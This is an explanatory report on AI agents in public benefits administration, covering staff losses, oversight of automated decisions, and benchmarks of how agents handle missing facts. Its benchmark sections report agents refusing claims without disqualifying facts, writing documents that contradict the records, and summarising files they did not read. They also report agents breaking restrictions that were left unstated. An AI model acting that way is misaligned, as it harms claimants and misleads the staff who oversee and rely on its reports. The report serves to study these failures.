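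Nobody can read a long file in five minutes, so the reviewers rely on the agent's summary. They can still catch a refusal that doesn't follow from the summary, but not one that is wrong because the summary left out a fact.

By this time the office hires few juniors, because the agent drafts the simple claims they used to learn on. When the last ten adjudicators retire, their successors have only ever reviewed drafts. If a court then bars the agent, or the supplier withdraws it, the office needs 40 trained people at once. California's recruits needed about six months even with experienced colleagues to teach them, and Canada's pay offices were slow to recover after Phoenix. Managers could take each of these steps without noticing any harm at the time.

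### Who has left the US government

Many experienced people have left the US government since the start of 2025, mostly because of a hiring freeze, layoffs and offers of paid leave to those who agreed to resign. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) publishes monthly figures, and its *Workforce Changes* puts the net loss between 20 January 2025 and September 2026 at 258,108 employees, although some defence data for September were still missing. The resignation offers account for 141,084 departures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) that 22 large agencies shrank by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026, and the Department of Education by over 45%.

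Agencies soon replaced some of these people. The Partnership for Public Service's *The replacement gap* (2026) matched 20,557 of those who took the offers to new hires in the same occupation and the same part of the agency. On average, the new hires were 1.4 grades lower on the federal pay scale. Newhouse's *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (2026) reports that OPM disputed the analysis and pointed out that about 85% of the leavers had not been replaced. Both can be right, and both raise doubts about what the agencies still know, because lower-grade replacements are probably less experienced and the remaining posts are empty.

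The tax agency lost 4,566 customer service representatives this way and couldn't train all their replacements before the 2026 filing season. On its busiest phone line, representatives answered 31% of calls, down from 46% the year before. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Rehired researchers, restored contracts* that the research arm of the Department of Education cut staff and contracts in a hurry, then had to rehire researchers and restore contracts.

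Social Security is a counterexample, at least on speed. Its workforce has shrunk by 14% since the start of 2025, and half of the 8,000 lost jobs involved dealing with the public (Bramwell, 2026, *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025*). Yet the agency says that callers to its national number waited 5.6 minutes on average in fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and that its backlog of initial disability claims fell by 23%. It also says that automated systems handled 40% of the calls (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). The shorter waits are a real improvement for callers, but these figures don't show how many callers got the right answer.

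### Veterans' claims: people decide, software summarises

In July 2026, officials from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability compensation to veterans, told Congress that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). One official, Robert Orifici, said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. According to GovCIO Media & Research, the department's automation office summarises claims for staff but does not automate them from end to end.

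The assurance covers who signs the decision, but not how much of the evidence that person reads. Another official, Margarita Devlin, told Congress that staff now have the information in front of them "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical records", as MeriTalk reported. This saves a lot of time, because gathering and digesting evidence used to take up 86% of the time a claim was pending. It also means the person deciding may never see a page that the summary leaves out.

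In December 2021, the department introduced an automated tool to collect blood pressure readings for hypertension claims. Staff made the final decisions, but the tool's data were incomplete and several decisions were wrong, according to Fox News. The department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the software had missed relevant information and failed to recognise duplicates. The department made changes, which the inspector general has since accepted. Jason Anderson, who rated claims until May 2025, could find what the tool had missed because he knew what should be in the file. He told The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, that the tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find missing information himself.

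At the July hearing, Democratic congresswoman Nikki Budzinski said that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that the tools often gave the remaining examiners incorrect information. She said some examiners felt like an "unpaid software tester". FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* also cites an April 2026 inspector general's report on 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters that left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely.

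The department denies that using more AI has led to more errors (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026), and its accuracy figures give it some support. In the spring of 2026, raters decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, which was below the 98% target but the best result in two years. The backlog had also fallen by more than 70% since the start of 2025. Accuracy had been close to 97% in early 2022. Some people blame the later fall on the 10,000 new employees the department hired around then, who needed time to learn. If they are right, inexperience hurt accuracy more than the software has.

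The accuracy figures come from specialists who recheck three to five claims per rater each month. If the specialists also work from the summary, they will miss the same pages as the rater, and the figures will be less useful.

### What states have automated

American states have gone further than the federal government. They are most active in food benefits, because a 2025 law will make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more pay part of the cost. In Michigan, David Knezek of the state's health department told legislators that staff could check only a small number of cases by hand, while a new AI tool could scan every case before payment (States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026)). In three months, the tool did 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors, or about $8.60 per review. The state says eligibility specialists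 remain responsible for every decision. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked for evidence that the tool works, especially on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language (Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026)).

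The error rate that states worry about doesn't count people they wrongly refuse. The federal government measures those mistakes separately and doesn't penalise states for them. Ho and colleagues found that 45% of refusals in 2023 were wrong or broke the required procedure, up from 34% in 2019. A reviewer who follows the tool's flags will spend her day on doubtful payments and won't see the families who were wrongly refused benefits.

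Some unemployment agencies let software settle claims without a person. Wisconsin had 770,000 claims waiting during the pandemic. Google trained a model for the state on past decisions, and for about six months the model either released a held claim for payment or left it to staff. The state's auditors projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8%, although an official said the model "made no mistakes". They also found that the agency had not monitored accuracy after its initial tests. The model released 169,257 holds, and about 9,300 of these would be errors if the auditors' lowest rate applied to them. It is unclear how this compares with staff. About 30% of states' decisions fail the federal quality audit, but that audit also counts poor explanations.

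Nevada has used AI to recommend decisions on unemployment claims and planned to extend it to appeals, where a tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence. The state expected this to cut the work "from several hours to just five minutes", with a person reviewing every recommendation. A reviewer can't reread a hearing transcript in five minutes, and an appeal is often the only stage when someone independent looks at the case. A former deputy director at the Department of Labor found it "a little bit concerning" that staff under pressure might treat the review as a formality.

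Kansas now adjudicates some claims automatically and leaves those that need judgement to its staff. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the state has also cut training for new employees from eight weeks to two. Part of this cut surely comes from replacing 1970s computers that were hard to learn. But if new employees handle only the difficult claims, they will need more training in casework than their predecessors, who could start on easy ones.

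| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Planned or funded | Tools to find errors in food benefits in Florida and West Virginia |
| In development | AI help with starting an unemployment claim in New Hampshire |
| Pilot | A tool that answers caseworkers' questions about food-benefit policy |
| In use, with staff deciding | Error-finding tools in Michigan and Nevada; evidence summaries at VA |
| Software settles some cases | Unemployment claims in Kansas, and in Wisconsin during the pandemic |
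| Paused indefinitely | A VA tool that would propose a disability rating |

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes New Hampshire's project, and Government Executive (2026) describes the policy tool. None of the systems in the table replaced a whole office of caseworkers. Schneier and Sanders' *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) cites the boldest plan, which was reported in The Washington Post. An unnamed official said that the administration's cost-cutting team ultimately aimed to replace "the human workforce with machines". Staff did leave in 2025, but not because AI took over their work.

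Schneier and Sanders also worried that a new leader could change what an agency does overnight by altering a single instruction to its AI agents. That can't happen with career officials, who usually outlast presidents and use their own discretion. Experienced staff are an imperfect safeguard, as Robodebt showed, but employees did raise the alarm over MiDAS, and an office without experienced staff has nobody to do that.

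### Britain and Germany

British civil servants use a tool called Redbox to summarise policy papers and another called Consult to group responses to public consultations. Jordan Urban of the Institute for Government, a think tank, warns that junior officials build their knowledge by doing basic tasks like these, so automating those tasks makes it harder to produce senior officials (Urban, 2025, *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*). Urban suggests reserving some basic tasks for juniors and sending them to work temporarily on the front line of a public service.

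Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six officials at six German agencies about overseeing agents. Specialist units approve a new system at set points, such as its launch, and seldom check it again. Continuous checking would therefore fall to the departments that use the agent, but the officials said staff there lack time and digital skills and tend to see oversight as one more burden. An agent approved in March could be following an outdated workaround by June. Six interviews with people from the same AI course can't show how common this is.

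### Do reviewers notice wrong advice?

Experiments with officials suggest that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendation, is not inevitable. In 2023 Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to AI recommendations. The officers were more inclined to trust and follow a recommendation when it agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare allowance scandal, which may have made them warier than usual.

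Selten's result is reassuring if the officer's intuition is sound, because she will resist bad recommendations. But if the software has the same bias she does, she will approve its mistakes. The experiment didn't test people with no experience of the work, but they would have little intuition to check a recommendation against.

In a more direct test of experience, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists in Germany classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

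| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The groups of radiologists performed about equally well when the system's suggestions were good and differed only when it failed. An agency that compares senior and junior reviewers on ordinary cases could therefore wrongly conclude that experience no longer matters. Even the very experienced radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions, so keeping veterans as reviewers does not guarantee that errors will be caught. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners handled wrong scores better, but they read the records themselves.

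Reviewers can also trust software too little. When Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare renewals of food benefits, decisions took longer on average, according to Ho and colleagues. Staff had little training in how the bot worked and redid what it had done. Redoing the work wasted time, though it probably kept them in practice.

### Losing the skill and the posts in which people learn it

The best-known measurement of lost skill also comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall, but the rest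 may mean that experienced doctors lost skill within months.

Staff can also learn from software, as the customer support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study did. But those workers still wrote the replies, whereas a caseworker who only approves decisions gets less practice. An agency could track its own staff's skills by having each adjudicator decide a few cases a month from the original file, without seeing the agent's draft, and comparing the results over time.

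It is harder to say whether junior posts are disappearing because of AI. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) examines US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. As an agency's workforce shifted towards occupations whose tasks AI could in principle perform, its share of routine posts fell and its share of expert posts grew. The measure is based on the jobs people held, not on whether their agency used AI, so AI may have played no part in the change. But the change would still cause problems for any agency that trains its experts in routine posts.

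### Ten thousand cases a day

A large agency might have an agent that handles 10,000 cases a day. If a person spends five minutes checking each one, the checks take about 833 hours. That requires about 104 reviewers, each checking cases for eight hours a day, not counting leave and training. Without the agent, the agency would need 417 people, each deciding 24 cases a day.

Reviewing the agent's decisions takes a quarter of the staff needed to make them, but only because a check takes five minutes and a decision takes 20. If reviewers open the whole file and ring the employer, they need as long as an adjudicator, and the agency needs as many staff as before. If the agency cuts the 104 reviewers to 20, they have 58 seconds for each case. The work is also monotonous. With 104 reviewers, each checks 96 cases a day, and if the agent makes a mistake in 1% of cases, about one of the 96 will contain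 an error.

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wasn't speaking for the officials who run food benefits. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously. Such monitoring could reveal an agent that opened a database it shouldn't, but not one that used only permitted files and refused the machinist because nobody had rung her colleagues. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he still favoured humans in the loop.

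### Sending people only the hard cases

The agent could pass only the 500 hardest of its 10,000 cases to staff, so they wouldn't have to review every case. This is a form of deferral, which means not deciding a case until someone has obtained a named missing fact or looked at the case. At an hour each, these cases would take 500 of the 833 hours, and an hour is long enough to make phone calls.

This works if the agent can tell which cases are hard. A claim with California's "Stop Payment Alert" would have looked simple to anyone who took the title literally. The agency should therefore spend the other 333 hours on cases chosen at random from the remaining 9,500. If 1% of those are wrong, there are 95 errors, and reviewers who recognise every error they see will find about three a day. That leaves 92 uncorrected, but after a week the staff would have about 15 examples and might notice that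 many had the same cause, and they could then search for the rest.

The staff doing this need to be very good, and beginners learn poorly from hard cases alone. Reserving basic work for people, as Urban suggests, would help. If the agency set aside another 500 ordinary cases a day for people to decide from scratch, it would need about 21 staff, far fewer than the 417 it started with. They would maintain the skill, and some could take over if the agent failed.

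### Letting agents check agents

A second agent could reread all 10,000 files every night. It would be well suited to checks with a definite answer, such as whether the wages in a decision match the payslips or whether a returned letter went to an old address. Such checks could have caught many of the mistakes in MiDAS that a five-minute human review might have missed.

Having a second agent check the first works much less well when both lack the same fact. Suppose the first agent gets 500 cases wrong and the second misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 50 errors remain. If half of the 500 result from a fact both agents lack, all 250 of those get through, along with 25 of the others. Using a different company's model may not solve this. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were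 both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors. In a benefits office the overlap could be greater, since both agents would use the same manual.

Someone also has to settle disagreements between the agents. A person who has never decided a case can only choose the explanation that sounds more convincing.

### When nobody is doing the job

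Supporters of automation can fairly reply that many of these posts are already empty. Alaska had 142 people processing food benefits when it needed nearly 200, and in 2023 it met the 30-day deadline in only 39% of cases. A family may be much better off with an imperfect agent that approves its application today than with an excellent caseworker who reaches it in two months.

The reply is strongest where the agent can only approve applications and staff handle everything else, as in Wisconsin. Even there, someone the software pays by mistake may later be told to repay the money. The reply is weaker for refusals, because an applicant who gets a quick but wrong refusal may not appeal, while one who is still waiting at least has an open claim. It is weakest where the agency created the vacancies itself. The tax agency paid thousands of telephone staff to resign and then got permission to replace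 many of them, so its shortage did not justify a worse check on its decisions.

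## What existing tests show about agents and missing knowledge

An agency considering replacing caseworkers with an AI agent can look up the agent's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a way of marking the results. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines how informative such scores are for a government office, using criteria drawn from the literature on public administration. Under these criteria, the tasks should be realistic, come from the public sector, and depend on each other like the steps of a real case, so that a wrong fact collected early affects the later steps. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

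None of the more than 1,300 papers reviewed met all of these criteria. Only eight described benchmarks with connected steps and public-sector tasks, covering courts, climate finance, logistics and security. Only 1.9% of papers reported any measure of fairness. The researchers used a language model for most of the reading and checked its labels against their own for 54 papers. The model labelled more tasks as having connected steps than they did, but fewer papers as relevant to the public sector, so it may have missed a few.

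New benchmarks have appeared since then. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, adds governance criteria and mentions other benchmarks on British public health guidance and on questions from British citizens. But a benchmark could meet all of Rystrøm and colleagues' criteria and still give the agent all the facts it needs.

### Tests that supply every fact

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend over six months compiling each annual comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. A benchmark called LaborBench turns their work into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state lets people draw benefits while they start a business. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put 1,647 of these questions to three legal research tools. STARA, which some of them helped develop, got 83% right. Commercial tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw got 64%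 and 58%; answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

Many of STARA's apparent mistakes were the lawyers' omissions. In five states, for example, the lawyers had overlooked schemes or laws for people starting a business. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so those tools' scores aren't comparable with the 92%. Any test that marks an agent against experienced staff could have the same problem, because even a careful answer key by experts can be wrong.

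No statute mentions the "Stop Payment Alert", so a tool could answer all 1,647 questions correctly and still withhold the machinist's money because of one. A knowledge gap is the difference between an agent's performance with a piece of undocumented knowledge and its performance without it. A test that supplies everything the agent needs measures only its performance with that knowledge, so it can't measure the gap.

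Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, asked agents questions about the records of a simulated company. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each got 25 of 27 right when the question or a company document stated every rule they needed. On eight questions that depended on an unstated fact, with three attempts at each, Fable 5.1 was right 15 times out of 24 and Sonnet 5 only 6 times. The first set of scores alone would have made the two models look equally good. Because the two sets contained different questions, the drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of the missing facts exactly.

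### Deciding without the facts

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about unemployment claims and the rules for them, using Colorado's law and its internal guide for adjudicators. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts that the decision legally depended on. The right response to these was to defer by answering "inconclusive". They gave four AI systems the same legal materials and a plain prompt, then tested three of them again with detailed instructions that included deferring when a critical fact was missing.

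| System | Complete cases, plain prompt | Incomplete cases, plain prompt | Complete cases, with instructions | Incomplete cases, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the plain prompt, the systems deferred correctly in only 15% of incomplete cases on average. Cases missing only one fact were the hardest, presumably because they looked complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained anything that would disqualify the claimant.

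But the plain prompt called for a "clear determination" and didn't mention that facts might be missing, so some of the failure came from the models following instructions. The 15% is a fair warning about careless prompts, but a poor estimate of what the models could do with a better one.

The instructions helped a lot on the incomplete cases, where GPT 5.2 went from 30% to 90%, but its score on the complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. A system that defers more readily will catch more files with a missing fact, but it will also delay people whose files are complete. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case, though it still decided more than half of the incomplete ones.

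With five more elaborate prompting methods, such as having several copies of the model debate the answer, GPT 5.2 still got only 49% to 64% of the incomplete cases right. Adding an instruction to look for gaps raised this to between 84% and 96%, but accuracy on complete cases dropped to between 50% and 74%.

### An evidence checklist for the machinist's claim

A staged checklist called SPEC did work, reaching 89% on both kinds of case. It has a model identify which facts the law requires before it evaluates the outcome. Afane and colleagues use a claim like the machinist's to explain the rules on pay cuts but don't report SPEC's result for it, so the steps below are what the method would probably produce.

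The system first copies out the passages on pay cuts from the law and the guide. Three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then work in turn:

1. The first agent turns the passages into a list, without judging anything. It includes the legal requirements, such as that she objected and did not accept the new terms, and the matters to consider, such as how similar workers responded to the cut.
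2. The second agent compares the list with the file. It finds the size of the cut, the local pay range and the fact that she left within a week. It finds nothing about whether she objected or what happened to her colleagues' pay, and marks both as critical gaps. It dismisses the rule about lost overtime, because her basic rate fell.
3. The third agent reviews the second one's work and can overrule it. It might accept that leaving within a week showed she had rejected the new terms. But it can't infer anything about her colleagues, so it answers "inconclusive" and names that as a missing fact.

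An adjudicator can then phone the employer and ask a precise question. The separate review seems to matter most. When the researchers merged the second and third agents, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 70%.

SPEC treats anything stated in the file as true unless another statement contradicts it, so it would accept an employer's unsupported claim that everyone had taken the same cut. The scores don't measure this weakness. But unlike MiDAS, which counted silence against claimants, SPEC doesn't count it against either side.

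The first agent could list the right facts largely because Colorado's staff had already put them in the guide, which the state does not release to the public. SPEC shows that a model can use experienced people's knowledge once someone has written it down in an organized way. The researchers never ran the systems without the guide, so nobody knows how much of the 89% depends on it. An agency whose manual leaves out what its adjudicators ask about shouldn't expect the same result.

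The missing facts were also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers wrote complete cases and then deleted something. In a real file, a fact is more often vague or disputed than absent. The employer may say that "most" staff accepted the cut, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough.

### What deferral costs

Afane and colleagues expected SPEC's advantage to be even greater in practice, because adjudicators seek more facts in 87% of real claims, compared with 56% in the test. That is true relative to the plain prompts, but not relative to GPT 5.2 with instructions.

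Suppose 870 of 1,000 claims lack a decisive fact and the other 130 are complete. If the accuracy rates from the test carried over, the errors would be:

| Method | Incomplete claims decided too soon | Complete claims wrongly decided or needlessly deferred | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 with instructions | 87 | 42 | 129 |
| SPEC | 96 | 14 | 110 |
| Deferring every claim | 0 | 130 | 130 |

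SPEC's lead over GPT 5.2 shrinks from nine percentage points to two, and GPT 5.2 does barely better than a system that never decides anything. Overall accuracy is the wrong way to choose between the systems, because a premature refusal can leave a family without income, while a needless deferral usually makes the family wait, often for weeks. An agency has to decide how many delays it would accept to prevent one wrong refusal, and then look at the two kinds of error separately.

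The 87% is uncertain. It comes from *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which covered only claims in which the worker had quit. Some of the adjudicators may also have asked for facts they didn't need.

### Asking what an experienced adjudicator would ask

Deferring a claim achieves little if the next question is bad. Magesh and colleagues observed that many of Colorado's adjudicators kept their own banks of questions, for example in a spreadsheet, and adapted them to each claim. These banks hold undocumented knowledge that a colleague could quickly copy if she knew it existed.

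The researchers tried to give a model the same ability by training it on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Eight adjudicators then drafted questions for 200 past claims, with the model's help in some weeks and without it in others. Six members of the state's quality team and senior management compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

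The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the agency's original questions in 54% of comparisons, and the original questions in 31%. With only 90 comparisons, this difference could be chance. They also preferred the adjudicators' own drafts to the model's. The model's help made no difference to the average quality of the adjudicators' drafts and saved about four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance too. Two adjudicators were exceptions. They said the model often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with its help.

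A model trained on the best people's questions did not match careful adjudicators, though it may have matched the office's usual work. The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog, knew they were being studied and may have been better than average. The model was also small, with eight billion parameters, because the claims data could not leave the state's systems and the researchers had to run the model there. A larger model might do better. Nobody sent the trial's questions to claimants, so the trial did not test whether better questions would have led to better decisions. RegLab (2026), the Stanford group behind the tool, describes it as a pilot that supports adjudicators and leaves the judgement to them.

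### Agents with a folder of files and a vague instruction

All of these tests gave the model a defined task, but officials often have to work out for themselves what needs doing. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave agents the files of four imaginary public bodies. One was running a public vote on part of a city's budget, another was planning hospital staffing, a third was assembling a course catalogue and the fourth was monitoring waterways. Each set of files contained unfinished business, such as a review awaiting a decision or a shortage that the agent could find only by comparing two files.

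The test covered ten models and 2,400 runs. With open instructions such as "Do what you want", the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records beyond the introductory files in only half of them. A short summary doesn't require much reading, so part of that drop may be harmless. But an office that received the summary would assume the agent had read the files it summarised.

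Another 600 runs used an instruction that a busy manager might give, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved much as before, mentioning at least one piece of unfinished business in 59% of runs and working on one in 3.1%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in these runs, was far more active. It worked on unfinished business in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a document that contradicted the records. Kozachek and Srivastava describe contradictions such as a budget figure or a count that differs from the files. A budget officer who had worked with the figures for years might notice them, but a new reviewer would have to look up each figure, with nothing else in the document to prompt a check.

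None of the other nine models contradicted the records in these runs, mostly because they wrote so little. The researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice and picked Mistral Small, which had written few files and no wrong ones. That may be sensible for an adviser, but an agency that counts wrong documents and ignores unfinished work will always favour a model that does nothing, just as overall accuracy in Colorado favoured deferring everything.

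The setting also made the agents look more passive than they might be in an office. The files never changed unless the agent changed them, no colleague replied, no deadline passed, and the agent could not ask anyone a question. In 32.4% of the runs with open instructions, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. The test recorded this as inaction, though many officials would respond the same way if they were handed a folder and told to do what they wanted.

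### Stronger models and facts that only people know

Most of the ten models were small or old, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The Colorado test used leading systems at the time, but stronger models have since replaced them. More recent tests suggest that the newer models are much better at finding a missing fact if somebody has recorded it.

In one of Gruenbaum and colleagues' questions, a customer was owed no discount for poor service according to the contract, but a salesperson had promised one on a recorded call. The agent had to find that promise and work out the amount. In one of its two set-ups, Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on all 12 attempts at questions of this kind.

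The agents did far worse when nobody had stated the clue. In one question, a customer had received several renewal offers, only one of which was still valid on the day the customer signed. Another required the agents to notice that the company had abandoned one planning project for a new one. Twelve agents made 72 attempts at these two questions, and only one attempt was correct. The strongest agents searched less on these questions than on any others and never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped once they found a plausible record.

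The researchers work for the company that makes the benchmark. They used a single simulated business and didn't test how well people would do. Still, the failures are striking because the records contained all the evidence.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing agents on planning tasks, such as delivery routes and staff rotas, where only a person knew the missing facts. For example, a dispatcher might know that one driver had to be back by 10:00, while the records gave a later time. Scores ran from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. On the same tasks, the best of four models scored 0.03 when it received every fact and 0.60 when it had to ask, a knowledge gap of 0.57.

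The agents did ask questions, but not very good ones. They found 39% to 52% of the facts that affected the plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models including GPT-5. When asked how much information a problem lacked, the models almost always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much and had trouble identifying which facts they needed.

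Tang and colleagues' agents often recovered once somebody rejected their first plan. A benefits agency can't rely on that, because the first plan may be a refusal that the claimant never appeals. After a wrong plan, real people also left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of replies, compared with 7% for a language model playing the same part. On the other hand, the rules limited people to answering questions about a specific thing, so the agent learned nothing by asking "Is there anything else I should know?", which is often the best question a newcomer can ask in a real office.

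Agents also don't seem to notice when they are missing a rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on several versions of 48 computer tasks. When the researchers made the restrictions on the agents' actions vaguer or removed them, the agents finished the work almost as often as before, with a drop of 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept to the original restrictions fell by 73 points. By the researchers' estimate, answering the agents' questions would have prevented few of these violations, probably because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to ask about it. In California, such an agent might have both filed a claim and paid it, without realising that the agency kept those jobs apart to prevent fraud.

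### Staff knowledge that the tests don't reach

Researchers have given the least attention to whether agents know whom to contact, although *BABA-Bench* (2026) begins to test this. Its 47 scenarios come from real cases in which someone helped a patient deal with the health system. The other parties may hide information, set a deadline or send the agent to somebody else. In this test, marking only the outcome makes agents look more reliable than they are, because an agent can reach the right result in a way that no office should accept.

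The table matches each kind of knowledge from the machinist's claim with the test that comes closest to it.

| What staff know | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts to seek | The Colorado questions and the planning tasks | Vague and disputed facts in real claims |
| Which data to distrust | The simulated company's conflicting records | Errors with no trace in the records, such as a miscopied licence number |
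| How vague terms are applied | The complete cases from Colorado | Cases on which experienced adjudicators disagree |
| Workarounds for faulty systems | None | Whether an agent can find or follow one |
| Whom to contact | The patient cases | Colleagues who help as a favour |
| The history behind a rule | The tasks with missing restrictions | Whether an agent can tell a fraud safeguard from an old habit |

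Existing tests leave out workarounds because researchers normally build test systems that work properly. They could easily add a misleading alert or a 20-minute delay, but they would need to know which faults real offices have, and the staff who know this rarely write benchmarks.

Tacit knowledge is harder to test. A program can mark an answer only if somebody has written down the right one, and nobody can do that for an adjudicator's sense that a story is inconsistent. The Colorado trial partly avoided this problem by having reviewers choose which set of questions they would rather send, instead of marking the questions against a list of criteria. Their choices could therefore reflect judgement they couldn't have explained, but they could also reflect the office's bad habits. An agency can run this kind of comparison only while it still employs experienced people who can act as reviewers.

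## How an agency could test an agent for knowledge gaps

An agency has to test an AI agent before experienced staff leave, because those staff can supply the hard cases and recognise the right answers. The test should use cases where following the written procedure gives the wrong answer. The agent should try them first without being told what the staff know, and then again after being told. Researchers have tried several parts of such a test, but no agency seems to have published results from all of them together, so the full test is a proposal.

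| Step | What researchers have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Collect exception cases | Kozachek and Srivastava planted unfinished business in imaginary files | Taking cases from veterans, appeals and past errors |
| Agree on the right results | Experts in each field reviewed those files | Several adjudicators and a lawyer deciding each case separately |
| Run each case with and without the undocumented fact | Tang and colleagues did this with planning tasks | Doing it with casework |
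| Score more than the decision | Afane and colleagues scored deferral separately | Scoring decisions, deferrals, questions and referrals together |
| Change a rule or corrupt a data feed | Huang and colleagues loosened or removed written restrictions | Making the change while the agent is working |

### Collecting the cases and agreeing on the answers

Veteran staff are the best source of test cases that left no trace in the files. An interviewer can ask them which system notices they ignore, what new staff get wrong and when they last stopped a colleague from following the manual. Decisions overturned on appeal also provide test cases, with the judge's ruling as the answer, but they cover only people who appealed. Complaints and corrected payments add mistakes that never reached a judge.

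Kozachek and Srivastava designed their test so that a public body could rebuild it from its own records before buying an agent. Staff copy a folder they already work in, remove personal details, mark the items that need action and record the correct outcome for each. A program can then score the agent's results by fixed rules.

The test case should start with the documents as they arrive, such as a claim form and an unopened letter, because a caseworker who summarizes the file for the test has already done the part that needed her knowledge. Rystrøm and colleagues note that reviews often blame failures such as MiDAS and the Dutch childcare scandal on too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it.

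Each exception case also needs a nearly identical counterpart in which the written procedure gives the right result. For a claim with California's harmless "Stop Payment Alert" item, the counterpart would be a claim with a real alert. Without these counterparts, an agent could get a perfect score by ignoring every alert.

Three experienced adjudicators should then decide each case separately and name the fact that settled it. A lawyer should check whether the law allows that fact to count. Sometimes the lawful answer is unsatisfactory. For example, an official handling Danielle Johnson's claim could not move a wage into another month. The best available response was to apply the regulation and alert someone with the power to change it, so the answer key should require both.

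### Running each case twice

In the first run, the agent gets the manual, databases and tools it would have at work. The second run is the same except for one added sentence of undocumented knowledge, such as "This item does not stop payments; look for a real alert on the claim." The table gives invented results for 200 exception cases.

| | Right with the fact | Wrong with the fact |
|---|---|---|
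| **Right without the fact** | 36 | 4 |
| **Wrong without the fact** | 116 | 44 |

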